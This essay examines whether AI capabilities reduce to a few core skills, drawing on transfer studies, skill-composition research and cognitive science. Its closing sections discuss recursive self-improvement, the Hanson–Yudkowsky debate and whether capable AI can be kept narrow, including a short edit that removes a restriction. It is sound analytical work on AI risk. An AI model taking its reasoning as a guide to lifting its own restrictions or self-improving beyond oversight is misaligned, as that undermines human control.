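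Reinforcement improved every score, including programming, although the training contained only mathematics. It mostly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "but" and "so", which suggests that the model had learned a way of reasoning useful in many domains. Imitation improved mathematics almost as much, but made the model worse at programming and following instructions. Both copies trained on the same problems, so a failure to transfer may come from the training method rather than a lack of shared skills. Huan and colleagues also tested more than twenty other models trained to reason. Most of those good at mathematics had not improved similarly elsewhere, but the ones trained by reinforcement did better.

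Reinforcement raised scores by about 55 points in planning and 43 in competition mathematics, but by only 2.6 in medicine and 0.8 in following instructions. The jump in planning may have little to do with mathematics. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without extended reasoning, scored 69.3 on planning but only 16.0 on the mathematics competition. The original model may have scored low on planning only because it didn't give its answers in the expected format. Answer format probably also explains the 2.3% score for detecting invented facts, since that test normally requires a yes or no and guessing would score about 50%.

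These problems affect the summary figures. Huan and colleagues divide a model's average proportional gain on other reasoning tests by its gain in mathematics. For the copy trained with reinforcement learning, the result is about 80%, but without the planning test it would be about 15%.

Programming shows a similar pattern. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared models whose initial training included computer code with models trained only on ordinary text. Including code made the models about twelve times as good at programming. It also improved their reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and their knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%.

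Language models therefore show clearer far transfer than people do, though they improve much less in other domains than in the one they were trained on. This may be because a model can already reason about science before the mathematics training but seldom does so step by step, and a little practice in mathematics gives it that habit, which most people already have.

### Combining skills

A short description could also work without any transfer, if a modest number of skills combine to achieve a vast number of goals. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) describe skills as building blocks for more complex skills. In their example, a child can learn to get to an airport much more easily if they can already walk and open doors.

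A set of k skills contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 skills can be combined into 4,950 pairs, and into more than 75 million sets of five. If a system's success at each combination follows from its separate skills, as it did in the exercise of ten additions, 100 entries are enough to describe its results on every combination.

A few core skills no longer give a shorter description of a system's abilities if the system has to learn each combination separately. Banerjee and colleagues found that the schoolchildren could do simple sums but could not combine different operations. Predicting the children's results on combined problems from their results on simple sums would have been misleading.

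Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, explain why larger models might get better at combining skills in ways they have rarely or never seen. They assume that each piece of text draws on a random selection of skills, and that a model shows its understanding by answering questions about the text. Suppose each passage needs four skills and a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages. If we join passages in pairs, each pair needs up to eight skills, and the model makes mistakes on at most 20% of pairs. A larger model that makes mistakes on 5% of single passages makes them on at most 10% of pairs, so it handles eight skills at least as well as the smaller model handles four. In general, halving the error rate doubles the number of skills a model can combine equally well.

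Contrary to this argument's assumption, a combined task can be harder than its two parts, because the parts may interfere with each other. For example, writing a sad limerick can be harder than writing a limerick or writing something sad.

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models combine skills. They took a list of about a hundred language skills, such as using a metaphor or a particular step of logic, and asked models to write a few sentences on a given topic that showed several randomly chosen skills at once. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, did reasonably well with five skills, while smaller models began to fail at two or three. GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen most of these combinations in training, because there are so many sets of five skills and each could go with many topics.

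The ability to combine skills may be trainable. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained two smaller models on texts by GPT-4 that combined up to three skills. The models then got better at combining four and five skills, and at combining types of skill absent from the training texts. Some of this improvement may come from learning this particular writing exercise. Still, the result suggests that a model could be described fairly briefly by listing its skills and giving the number it can use at once.

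### A long list of skills

The list of skills might be very long. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of many discrete skills, each of which it either has or lacks. One skill might be continuing a numbered list, and another knowing when a line of text should end. The researchers assume that a few skills are useful very often and most are useful rarely, and that networks learn the most useful ones first. A network's average error can then fall smoothly as it grows, even though it acquires each skill abruptly. They demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial tasks. In language models, they found groups of predictions that seemed to rely on the same skill, but it is much less certain that these groups match the discrete skills the models actually learned.

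In their model, the frequency with which a skill is needed follows a power law: the nth most common skill is needed in proportion to 1/n^(1+α), where α depends on the kind of data. This table shows how often a system would have the skill it needs, if there were 10,000 skills and it had learned only the most common ones:

| Skills learned | Frequency proportional to 1/n | Frequency proportional to 1/n² |
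|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 94% |
| 100 | 53% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 99.9% |

Under the steeper law, ten skills would be a small core. Under the flatter one, a system needs about 3,800 skills to cover 90% of cases. Language models improve slowly as they grow, which in this theory means that α is small and language is closer to the flatter law.

A core of common skills is less useful when tasks need several skills. Under the flatter law, a system with the 100 most common skills has the skill it needs for 53% of single-skill tasks. If a task needs five skills, drawn independently, the system has all five about 4% of the time. With the 1,000 most common skills, this rises to about 26%.

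How we count goals also affects whether a long-tailed list qualifies as a small core. A hundred skills can account for much of a system's profile if common goals appear on the list more often than rare ones, but they account for only 1% of it if 10,000 goals appear once each and each needs a different skill.

A system with thousands of skills can still have a simple profile. If a network learns skills strictly in order of how common they are, anyone who knows that order can describe the network with one number, the number of skills it has learned. With 10,000 skills, this takes about 13 bits. The order works like a difficulty ranking, and researchers could in principle estimate it from the training data without looking at the network's results. A single order would work less well for people, because a nurse and a carpenter need different skills most often. Describing them both would require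 a separate order for each trade or a long list of exceptions.

A description of a system's abilities can also be shorter when some skills build on others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to make networks that were good at only one thing. In an artificial task where complex skills depended on simpler ones, networks learned a complex skill much faster when their training also covered the simpler ones. Training on a narrow set of examples could therefore fail to produce even the narrow skill. They also tried to extract single skills from larger networks by removing the parts that seemed unnecessary, but the skills were often not confined to separate parts.

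If a system can't have a complex skill without the simpler ones it builds on, then a list of the system's skills can include the complex one and leave out the rest. We can then describe a chain of such skills like a domain with its own threshold, by stating how far along the chain the system has got.

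## Arguments from human versatility and from evolved specialisation

People can learn to fly aircraft, prove theorems and audit accounts, although none of these activities existed while the human brain was evolving. Those who think a few core skills can summarise a system's ability to achieve goals count this versatility among their best evidence. Those who expect many separate abilities point out that the brain has many parts that do different jobs, and that natural selection shaped it for a limited range of problems.

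### The comparison with chimpanzees

The argument from versatility has three steps:

1. People master many domains for which evolution gave them no instincts.
2. They outdo chimpanzees in nearly all of these domains at once.
3. The domains must therefore have a lot of underlying mental work in common, and people must be better at that work than chimpanzees are.

Bees are born able to build hives, and beavers are born able to build dams. People are born with neither ability, but an engineer can study both animals and design a dam with a honeycomb core. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an If Anyone Builds It article that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives the examples of the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles an hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface. People have flown faster and dived deeper in vehicles they designed, although their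 distant ancestors rarely had to build anything more complicated than a spear.

One weakness of this evidence is that people drew up the list of domains, and they naturally think of things that people do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, mention things people can't do, such as detecting electrical fields in water, dodging softballs while hovering, or calculating a hundred digits of π in their heads. A list with many goals like these would make human abilities look much patchier. But we would still have to explain people's success with aircraft and accounts, because they can't have evolved instincts for either.

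Salamon and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Steven Pinker, suggest that people use the abilities they have in place of those they lack. For example, someone can think about an abstract idea by picturing it, using abilities that evolved for seeing. If so, human versatility could come from reusing a modest number of specialised abilities. A short description would still be possible, but it would list several core skills instead of a single general one.

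The comparison with chimpanzees is meant to show that human successes in different domains have a common cause. If the two species were equally likely to be better in each of twenty unrelated domains, the chance of humans being better in all twenty would be about one in a million. But the common cause could be almost anything that distinguishes humans from chimpanzees, including brains about three times as large, language, long childhoods and schools.

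### Culture and accumulated knowledge

People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone wrote anything down, and they built no aircraft in that time, so something besides the brain must have mattered. Stuart Armstrong remarks in the discussion below his *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) that human society took a long time to become as powerful as it is now, and that building on past knowledge was the key.

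Human versatility may belong to individuals or to whole societies. Building a moon rocket takes thousands of specialists, each with training that most of the others lack. A society treated as one system has an extremely broad profile of abilities, but that profile could be the sum of many narrow ones.

Cultural knowledge is itself both general and specialised. Salamon and colleagues observe that communities have become much more capable through a few simple and widely useful inventions, such as the scientific method and markets, and through a long series of special-purpose ones, such as potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals.

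But culture can't be the whole explanation. Chimpanzees raised among people have access to human tools and teachers, yet they don't learn skills such as accountancy. Something in the human brain lets people learn about very varied subjects, and this could be a small set of abilities, such as language and imitation.

The argument therefore gives good support for a common ability to learn, but much less for a common ability to perform. An untrained person, like a chimpanzee, can't fly an aircraft. Someone who hears that the nurse in Lisbon is human can infer a lot about what she could have learned, but still needs to be told which skills she has.

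### Blue cars and red cars

Driving blue cars and driving red cars are an extreme case of two domains that share underlying work. A sceptic might call them separate abilities because the cars look different, they go to different places, and no two journeys present exactly the same problems. But nobody knows in advance what a blue car will meet on the road, so a driver who can take any blue car anywhere must be able to cope with ice, roadworks and stray dogs. The same range of problems comes up in red cars, so a driver who could handle only blue cars would need some extra feature that made it fail in red ones.

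People who expect a common core of skills think many domains are more alike than they look. Brain research has already suggested some hidden similarities, such as those between a captain's work and a smith's, so they expect to find more.

But researchers have also been surprised to find that a task needed less general ability than they expected, as when Deep Blue won at chess just by searching through moves. People who believe in a common core accept that some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, have specialised solutions. No level of general ability is known to be enough to reverse a good hash function. We therefore can't assume that further research will only reveal more similarities.

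Most disagreements are about pairs of domains that are less alike than blue and red cars but more alike than playing noughts and crosses and recognising cats. The car example can't show how alike a particular pair is. Training studies found little transfer between distant tasks in people, but this doesn't settle the question either, because every healthy adult may already have the skills that chimpanzees lack. In that case, a chess course would add only knowledge of chess, even if those skills are what make chess possible.

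### A mind made of many programs

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby are leading supporters of the opposite view. Salamon and colleagues cite their 1994 work for comparing human intelligence to a Swiss army knife, a collection of specialised solutions to the problems our ancestors faced.

Tooby (2015) argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that, because a brain is tiny compared with the world, a mental program has to throw away nearly all the information it could use. What it should keep depends on its job, because the details that reveal an emotion in a face are useless for predicting where a stone will fall. So a program that is good at one thing will be bad at others, which Tooby calls the iron law of intelligence. Natural selection kept the programs that helped our ancestors leave descendants, and those programs never faced all possible problems. Tooby concludes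 that intelligence grows when different programs are added together, and that there is no master algorithm to discover.

Research on the general factor shows that people who do better on one mental test tend to do better on others. If the iron law applied to whole people, they should tend to do worse. This correlation doesn't refute Tooby, because people may differ in their total resources. Rich households spend more than poor ones on both food and travel, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other. But the correlation does mean that trade-offs between programs are a poor guide to how one person's abilities compare with another's.

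A mind made of specialised programs also needs rules for deciding which program takes over when they conflict. Tooby recalls being halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, torn between terror of falling and the need to reach safety. The mind also needs ways to pass information between programs that store it differently. Connecting twenty programs directly would require a translator for each of 190 pairs, while a common format would require only twenty translators. The rules and the common format would be useful in every domain, so even a mind made of specialised programs may have something like core skills.

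Tooby's theory explains skill at recognising faces more easily than skill at accountancy, since no program for accountancy can have evolved. He could answer that people combine old programs in new ways, much as Pinker suggests. The dispute would then be partly about whether skill at combining programs counts as a general ability.

### Separate regions and common principles

Marvin Minsky reached a similar conclusion in a different way. His "Society of Mind" theory, developed in the 1970s and 1980s, describes intelligence as the work of many simple and very different processes. Asked what trick makes us intelligent, he answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." Nielsen writes in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* that Minsky later defended the theory by pointing out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which take part in different mental activities.

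Nielsen adds evidence from human universals, which are behaviours found in every known culture, such as music, dance, pronouns, verbs and swearing. Together with the similar layout of everyone's brain, these suggest that evolution built in many special behaviours. But a universal behaviour need not be innate. People everywhere learn that fire burns, because fire is the same everywhere.

Selective deficits, such as losing the ability to recognise faces but not objects, show that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. They don't show that the parts work on different principles, because parts that work the same way can also fail separately, as when one of two identical radiators breaks and only one room goes cold.

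Deficits like these make domains useful in a description. Suppose 40 of 1,000 goals involve recognising faces, and an injured person fails exactly those 40. Listing 40 scattered failures would take about 238 bits. If the listener already knows how the goals divide into 25 domains, naming the failed domain takes fewer than five bits.

Nielsen replies to Minsky that different brain regions may arise from common principles. Comets, planets and stars seem to move in very different ways, yet Newton explained all their motions with one law of gravitation. As evidence, Nielsen cites the experiment on newborn ferrets in which the hearing region learned to process signals from the eyes. If a region's job depends on the signals it receives, then each region may do the same job in everyone's brain simply because everyone's nerves take the same routes.

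The ferret experiments support a shared learning rule for two senses, which is a much narrower claim than a shared rule for language, planning and social life. The visual map in the ferrets' hearing region was also untidy, which may mean that this region is partly specialised before it receives any signals. Nielsen thinks nobody has argued convincingly against common principles, but nobody has stated principles that explain the brain's regions the way Newton's law of gravity explains the motion of the planets.

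### Armstrong's doubts about generalists

Armstrong believes general intelligence is possible, but he suspects that people overestimate how likely it is. AI researchers had hoped for it since 1956. By 2014 they had built programs that won at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and cars that could drive themselves but do little else. He thinks this record should lower our confidence that general systems are feasible, and asks whether a generalist might be hopelessly worse than a specialist.

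He illustrates the possibility with three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of its scores, so a weakness in any of them is costly. He then supposes that these three systems would take equal effort to build:

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

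The specialist is the most powerful, even though the formula favours balance. Combining two specialists in one brain might not increase power. If scores of (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) combined to give only (21, 21, 5), the power would be 2,205, less than that of either specialist alone.

This result depends on the assumption about effort. The specialist's scores add up to 110, and the generalist's to 30. If effort depended on the total instead, a specialist might score (20, 5, 5) for the same effort as the generalist, giving a power of only 500. Armstrong's example shows that specialists could be more powerful than generalists, but it gives no evidence that real abilities take effort in the way it assumes.

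Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked why evolution hasn't filled every niche with specialists if they are so much better. People became chemical engineers and programmers before any specialised animal intelligence did. Armstrong answered that most animal intelligence is highly specialised, and that a little understanding and planning may help a great deal. Dai replied that this would make a modest amount of general ability very powerful.

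The objection is weaker than it looks, because chemical engineering is far too recent for evolution to have produced a specialist in it. The example does show that general learners have the advantage of being able to enter a new domain within one lifetime, though a specialist might still do better if one existed.

### Brain size, convergent evolution and the record of AI

Salamon and colleagues try to weigh evidence for both sides. They ask how much design work it took to produce intelligence, and how much of that work used simple, general methods. These questions are about mechanisms, so the answers are only indirect evidence about capability profiles.

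If the principles of intelligence are simple, evolution should be able to make an animal cleverer by adding more of the same brain tissue, as an engineer can speed up a parallel computer by adding circuits; otherwise, each improvement should require a new special trick. Salamon and colleagues cite studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among people and rats, and across species.

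The correlations within a species are more useful than those across species, where a larger brain might have room for more specialised programs. Members of the same species presumably have much the same set of mental programs, so a larger brain is unlikely to contain extra ones. But good health in childhood could increase both brain size and test scores.

They also point out that complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The common ancestor of octopuses and humans resembled a flatworm. If several lineages got from there to complex learning, it can't be extremely hard to evolve. But nervous systems themselves might have needed a very unlikely coincidence, and we would not notice, because any creature able to ask the question must already have a nervous system.

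However, separate lineages may have evolved different kinds of intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues write that much of an octopus's neural processing takes place in its arms, which pluralists take as a sign that its intelligence isn't a version of ours. Oldenburg and colleagues also mention Clark's nutcracker, which can remember where it stored thousands of seeds. The bird belongs to the crow family, one of the groups that Salamon and colleagues cite for complex learning, but its memory looks like a specialised adaptation.

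The remaining evidence is mixed. People are good at tasks that mattered to their ancestors, such as seeing and finding their way, but poor at others, such as long mental arithmetic. Salamon and colleagues infer that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones. But a computer chip can run almost any program without being designed for that program, so at least the hardware for intelligence can be general. In AI, they count Bayesian networks, a method for reasoning about probabilities, as a general advance, and the method Google used to rank web pages as a special trick. Overall, they lean modestly towards simple principles but call their evidence extremely preliminary.

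The evidence from animals has weakened since 2010, because the low correlations that Poirier and colleagues found between cognitive abilities suggest at most a weak general factor. The evidence from AI has changed much more. Salamon and colleagues wrote that brains far outperformed programs at most visual tasks. But in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that developers were using neural networks widely for image recognition within months of their success in 2013, and such networks now control automatic brakes in cars.

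Methods have also become more general. Deep Blue's program couldn't play draughts, but as *If Anyone Builds It* recounts, a variant of the first algorithm to master Go also broke records at chess and excelled at Atari video games. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis describes a similar approach to Go, which has about 10^170 possible positions, and to proteins, which can fold into about 10^300 shapes. In both cases, a network learns which possibilities are plausible, so the system has to search only a tiny fraction of them. Board games and biology therefore share an important subproblem, as we would expect from the argument from versatility.

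The resulting systems can still be narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, learned from about 150,000 known structures, and that knowledge would not help it play Go. Language models challenge Armstrong's reading of the record more seriously, since one trained model can now write programs, solve competition mathematics problems and answer medical questions. But Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some models send each query to a different subset of their parameters, so part of their breadth may come from specialisation inside the model.

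### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

These results haven't ended the dispute over whether human intelligence is general. In his interview, LeCun says that it is "very specialized", and that otherwise a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess. He adds that people once made careers out of filling in tables of logarithms, which computers do far better. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his explanation that people are worse at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the many possible sequences of moves.

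Hassabis replied that it is amazing people invented chess at all. In his own interview, he calls the brain "extremely general and adaptable", since people have used brains that evolved for hunting and gathering to build telescopes, jets and computers. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but stresses that people can build tools to help them learn.

LeCun and Hassabis judge different systems by different goals. LeCun compares one unaided person with a machine at a task that favours speed and memory. Hassabis considers what many generations achieved together using tools, so his examples are open to the reply about culture. Neither disputes the other's facts, and LeCun says that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, some philosophers and scientists think the word can be used without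 exact boundaries, because humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect an AI system that both predicts how proteins fold and does laundry to be worse at the protein task than a specialist with the same resources. One reason is that tasks can compete for capacity in a network, so that learning one harms performance on another, although tasks with a shared structure can also help each other. Another is that planning becomes intractable when an agent must be ready for every kind of environment, whereas a specialist can use shortcuts that work in its own environment.

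The one exception they allow is that a generalist might match the specialist if it developed specialised parts inside. This makes the claim hard to refute, because one could say that any successful generalist had developed such parts. A capability profile couldn't settle the matter, since it shows only that the system can fold both.

In place of generality, they propose to judge systems by how quickly they learn new and useful tasks. If Anyone Builds It defends the idea of general intelligence but reaches nearly the same standard, advising readers to ask how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. Both sides therefore agree that speed and breadth of learning matter, but they disagree about how far a learner's speed in one area, such as proteins, will carry over to another, such as laundry.

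### Strange intelligence

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that many such disagreements persist because researchers interpret the same evidence using different ideas of intelligence. When larger language models do better on many tests, realists see progress towards one general ability, while pluralists see a larger stock of statistical patterns, each useful for some of the tests. When a model fails, realists tend to look for a missing component that engineers could add, while pluralists tend to look for a basic difference between the model and a human mind.

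Their main example contrasts a 2023 paper that called GPT-4 an early form of general intelligence with an essay by Melanie Mitchell, who warned against treating narrow successes as first steps towards general intelligence. She quotes a comparison of such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell wrote in 2021, before GPT-4 existed, so the contrast is less direct than it looks. Researchers can test part of the disagreement by checking whether a short description of a model predicts its results on new tasks.

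Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism also has a problem. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts as a separate intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent, and the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes between them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists in degrees, as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but deny that one number can measure it without arbitrary choices. Suppose system A scores 90 on one type of task and 30 on another, while system B scores 50 and 60. If both types count equally, A has the higher average, 60 to 55. If the second type counts double, B has the higher average, 57 to 50, and no fact about A or B determines which weights are right.

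Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI systems combine superhuman abilities with failures that few people would have. For example, an image classifier may recognise thousands of objects but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Changes to a picture that people can't see can also fool classifiers, and researchers have found that the classifiers are often responding consistently to real features of the picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people are unintelligent. Likewise, they argue that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a language model has the other abilities that usually go with that score in people.

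This is a good argument against ranking all systems on one scale, but it doesn't show that their profiles need long descriptions. A few numbers could describe A and B completely without ranking them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses more information the more weakly abilities correlate, and these correlations are weak in animals but strong between language-model benchmarks.

How strange a system seems also depends on what the listener already knows. Someone who knows only people would have to describe an AI system as being like a person, with a long list of exceptions such as the strawberry. Someone who knew which features the classifier uses might be able to replace much of that list with a short rule.

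## What the answer implies for forecasts about AI

Some writers argue that because abilities share a common core of skills, AI will improve suddenly, or nobody will be able to limit a capable system to narrow tasks. Others argue that there is no reason to worry because abilities are many and separate. These inferences all need extra premises, mostly about how systems are built and what limits their progress.

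### From a common core to sudden progress

The AI pioneer John McCarthy said human-level AI would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", and he expected the breakthroughs to come before the big project. According to Salamon and colleagues, if intelligence follows from a few simple principles, human-level AI would come from a conceptual breakthrough and so arrive with little warning. AI systems that surpassed people would have a large advantage in designing still better ones, so growth past the human level could be sudden. But people might also understand the principles well enough to build powerful systems that are demonstrably safe. If there are no such principles, Salamon and colleagues expect gradual progress through opaque systems that are too complicated for anyone to prove safe or control in advance.

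Language models don't fit either list. They are broad, but developers improved them over several years, largely by adding computing power and data. What the networks have learned is also very hard to describe.

A system with a short capability profile can be hard to build. Legg's predictor has a profile of roughly one threshold, but above a certain complexity nobody can prove that a particular program is such a predictor. The forecasts of Salamon and colleagues depend on how simple the design principles are, which we can't infer from the length of the profile.

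The LessWrong post that contrasted compact and ensemble intelligence argues that improvements bring much steeper returns under the compact hypothesis. A better general method of prediction would help in every domain at once, and the gains could compound. Under the ensemble hypothesis, each domain needs its own improvements, whose returns soon diminish, so progress would be slow.

The difference could be smaller than this suggests. Suppose that improving twenty separate skills takes twenty times as much computing power as improving one common skill. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, computing power would grow twentyfold in about two years and a thousandfold in about five. If computing power were all that each skill needed, twenty unrelated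 skills could improve together with only a short delay. Cheap automated programming could have a similar effect by making it possible to produce a specialised program for each domain.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about sudden progress in a series of blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. According to a summary in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), they mainly disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put that chance below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

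Hanson thinks a mind's power comes mostly from its content (the many things it knows and the routines it uses) and much less from its overall design. He compares a mind to New York. Few people would move to a new city with better-placed roads and subways, because a city's contents matter far more than its layout. Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, adds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that even the rare broad ones usually need many small ones to support them.

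Hanson's main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built computer tools and used them to develop better tools. The team's work was far ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive than its rivals. Hanson argues that this is because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

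Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a tool makes one activity 50% more productive, and that activity accounts for 5% of a team's performance, the team improves by only 2.5%. If the activity accounts for half, the team improves by 25% and has a much better chance of finding the next improvement. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would improve most of what determines its performance. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to stop almost at once or to accelerate enormously.

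His arithmetic doesn't show which of these would happen. If every gain led to another half as large, the gains would be 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, and would never add up to more than 100%. To keep accelerating, the AI would have to keep finding large enough improvements, which might become harder to find. One general method of thinking wouldn't prevent that, since the method might be easy to improve once and very hard to improve again.

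Hanson's position is compatible with fast progress. He thought machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow much faster than it does now, with the gains spread among many competitors. His argument about small contributions is mainly a reason to doubt that one system would get far ahead of all the others.

### How the predictions fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scores the two men's predictions and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts that Hanson thought promising. But he thought a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a roughly human-level mind, and he expected AI systems to have trouble sharing what they had learned. Hanson gave more weight to hardware, and expected designs to become standardised so that improvements would spread.

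The evidence on content is mixed. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, while language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. Readers disputed several of the scores, and the review's author found it hard to extract clear predictions from either side.

The same review separates the claim that AI needs only a few insights from the claim that its design will be simple. A few insights are enough to explain how to steer a rocket, for example, but rockets are still complicated machines.

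AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change Hanson's view of intelligence. Gundlach and colleagues may have found such an example. They measured algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a language model needs to reach the same performance. For the period up to 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain over an older type of network. Replacing that type with the *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounts for another 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally.

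This looks more like a few large insights than thousands of small ones. But the insights helped more with more computing power. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the older network needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Someone who discovered the transformer on a small computer would have gained much less from it than a company with a large data centre. The factor of 352 is an extrapolation, since the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million parameters.

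### When improvement feeds on itself

Yudkowsky announced a successor to the debate in *New report* (2013). It asks what returns an investment in thinking brings, and whether reinvesting them makes the process die out or blow up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a precise condition. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

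s + r × c > 1.

Each letter is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% increase in another. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, AI systems become c% more capable. When AI systems become 1% more capable, the pace of new improvements rises by r%. The letter s is the direct effect of better algorithms on that pace, and it is low when good ideas become harder to find.

With invented values of s = 0.4, r = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the total is 0.8, so the growth rate falls over time. If r rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. Even AI that did all the research could fail to meet the condition, because it might need more computing power for experiments or run into steeply diminishing returns.

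Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress accelerates by itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents launched, and they think it has been rising. By these estimates, AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself in September 2026, but the estimates are uncertain enough that it could soon start to.

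The condition doesn't depend on the number of core skills, but that number could affect what happens once the condition is met. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as optimising the training of AI systems, from the *broad* capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve quickly at narrow capabilities and slowly at broad ones. The more skills the two kinds of work share, the more rapid progress in narrow capabilities would spread to broad ones. A common core is therefore stronger evidence that rapid progress would spread across the economy than that it would begin.

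### Keeping a system narrow

Suppose a company wants an AI that can do biological research but can't manipulate people. If the two abilities share most of their machinery, as driving blue cars and driving red cars do, a system with one is close to having the other. Yudkowsky compared human-like performance in only one field to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He accepted that a program could be superhuman at chess in a narrow, unhuman way, but doubted that such an approach would work for biological research.

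Part of biological research turned out to have a narrow solution. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, but it can't plan an experiment or write a persuasive letter. Yudkowsky's argument is more plausible for a system that has to do the whole research job, from choosing a question to interpreting unexpected results, because that work uses many abilities that are useful elsewhere.

One way to measure how close two abilities are is conditional complexity, the number of bits it takes to turn a program with the first ability into a program with the second. If a driving program refuses to start in a red car, a very short edit removes the restriction. But a short edit can be hard to find. A program that can't reverse a particular hash may be only 256 bits away from one that can, and there is no known way to work out those bits by reasoning. So even if two abilities are close in this sense, a system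 with one won't necessarily acquire the other soon.

High correlations between benchmarks are weak evidence that two abilities are close, because developers may have trained their models for both. Training experiments are more informative, and they suggest that some pairs of abilities are closer than others. When Huan and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, it improved much more at programming than at medicine. Removing an ability is a separate problem. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found that skills often overlap inside a network. A developer who tried to remove a dangerous skill could therefore damage useful ones.

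A system can also be narrow because it lacks knowledge. A system that was excellent at engineering but had no information about human psychology would be bad at manipulating people, however general its learning method. This would protect people only until the system got that information, and a fast general learner might not need much of it.

### Many separate abilities and reassurance

If intelligence is a long list of abilities, calling an AI "smarter than humans" may be meaningless, and some people conclude that warnings about such systems are confused. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies with an example of two siblings. If one composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no fact about who is smarter. But if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, it would be silly to insist that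 they are equals.

In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's example, the ranking of system A (90 and 30) and system B (50 and 60) depended on the weights, but a third system that scored 95 and 65 would beat both under any positive weights. Real systems seldom beat their rivals on every skill, and counting the skills on which they do can mislead, since two thousand trivial skills may matter less than one dangerous one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore relies on the claim that AI will surpass people at skills of great practical importance. Supporting that claim requires evidence about each of those skills, but not a single scale.

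The case for rapid self-improvement doesn't require intelligence to be a single ability. Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, compares intelligence to strength, a useful word because different kinds of strength tend to go together. The correlation between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, is 0.72, and the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands is 0.76. He imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger still, even though strength is only a bundle of related abilities. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at designing chips could help to build the hardware for a more capable AI.

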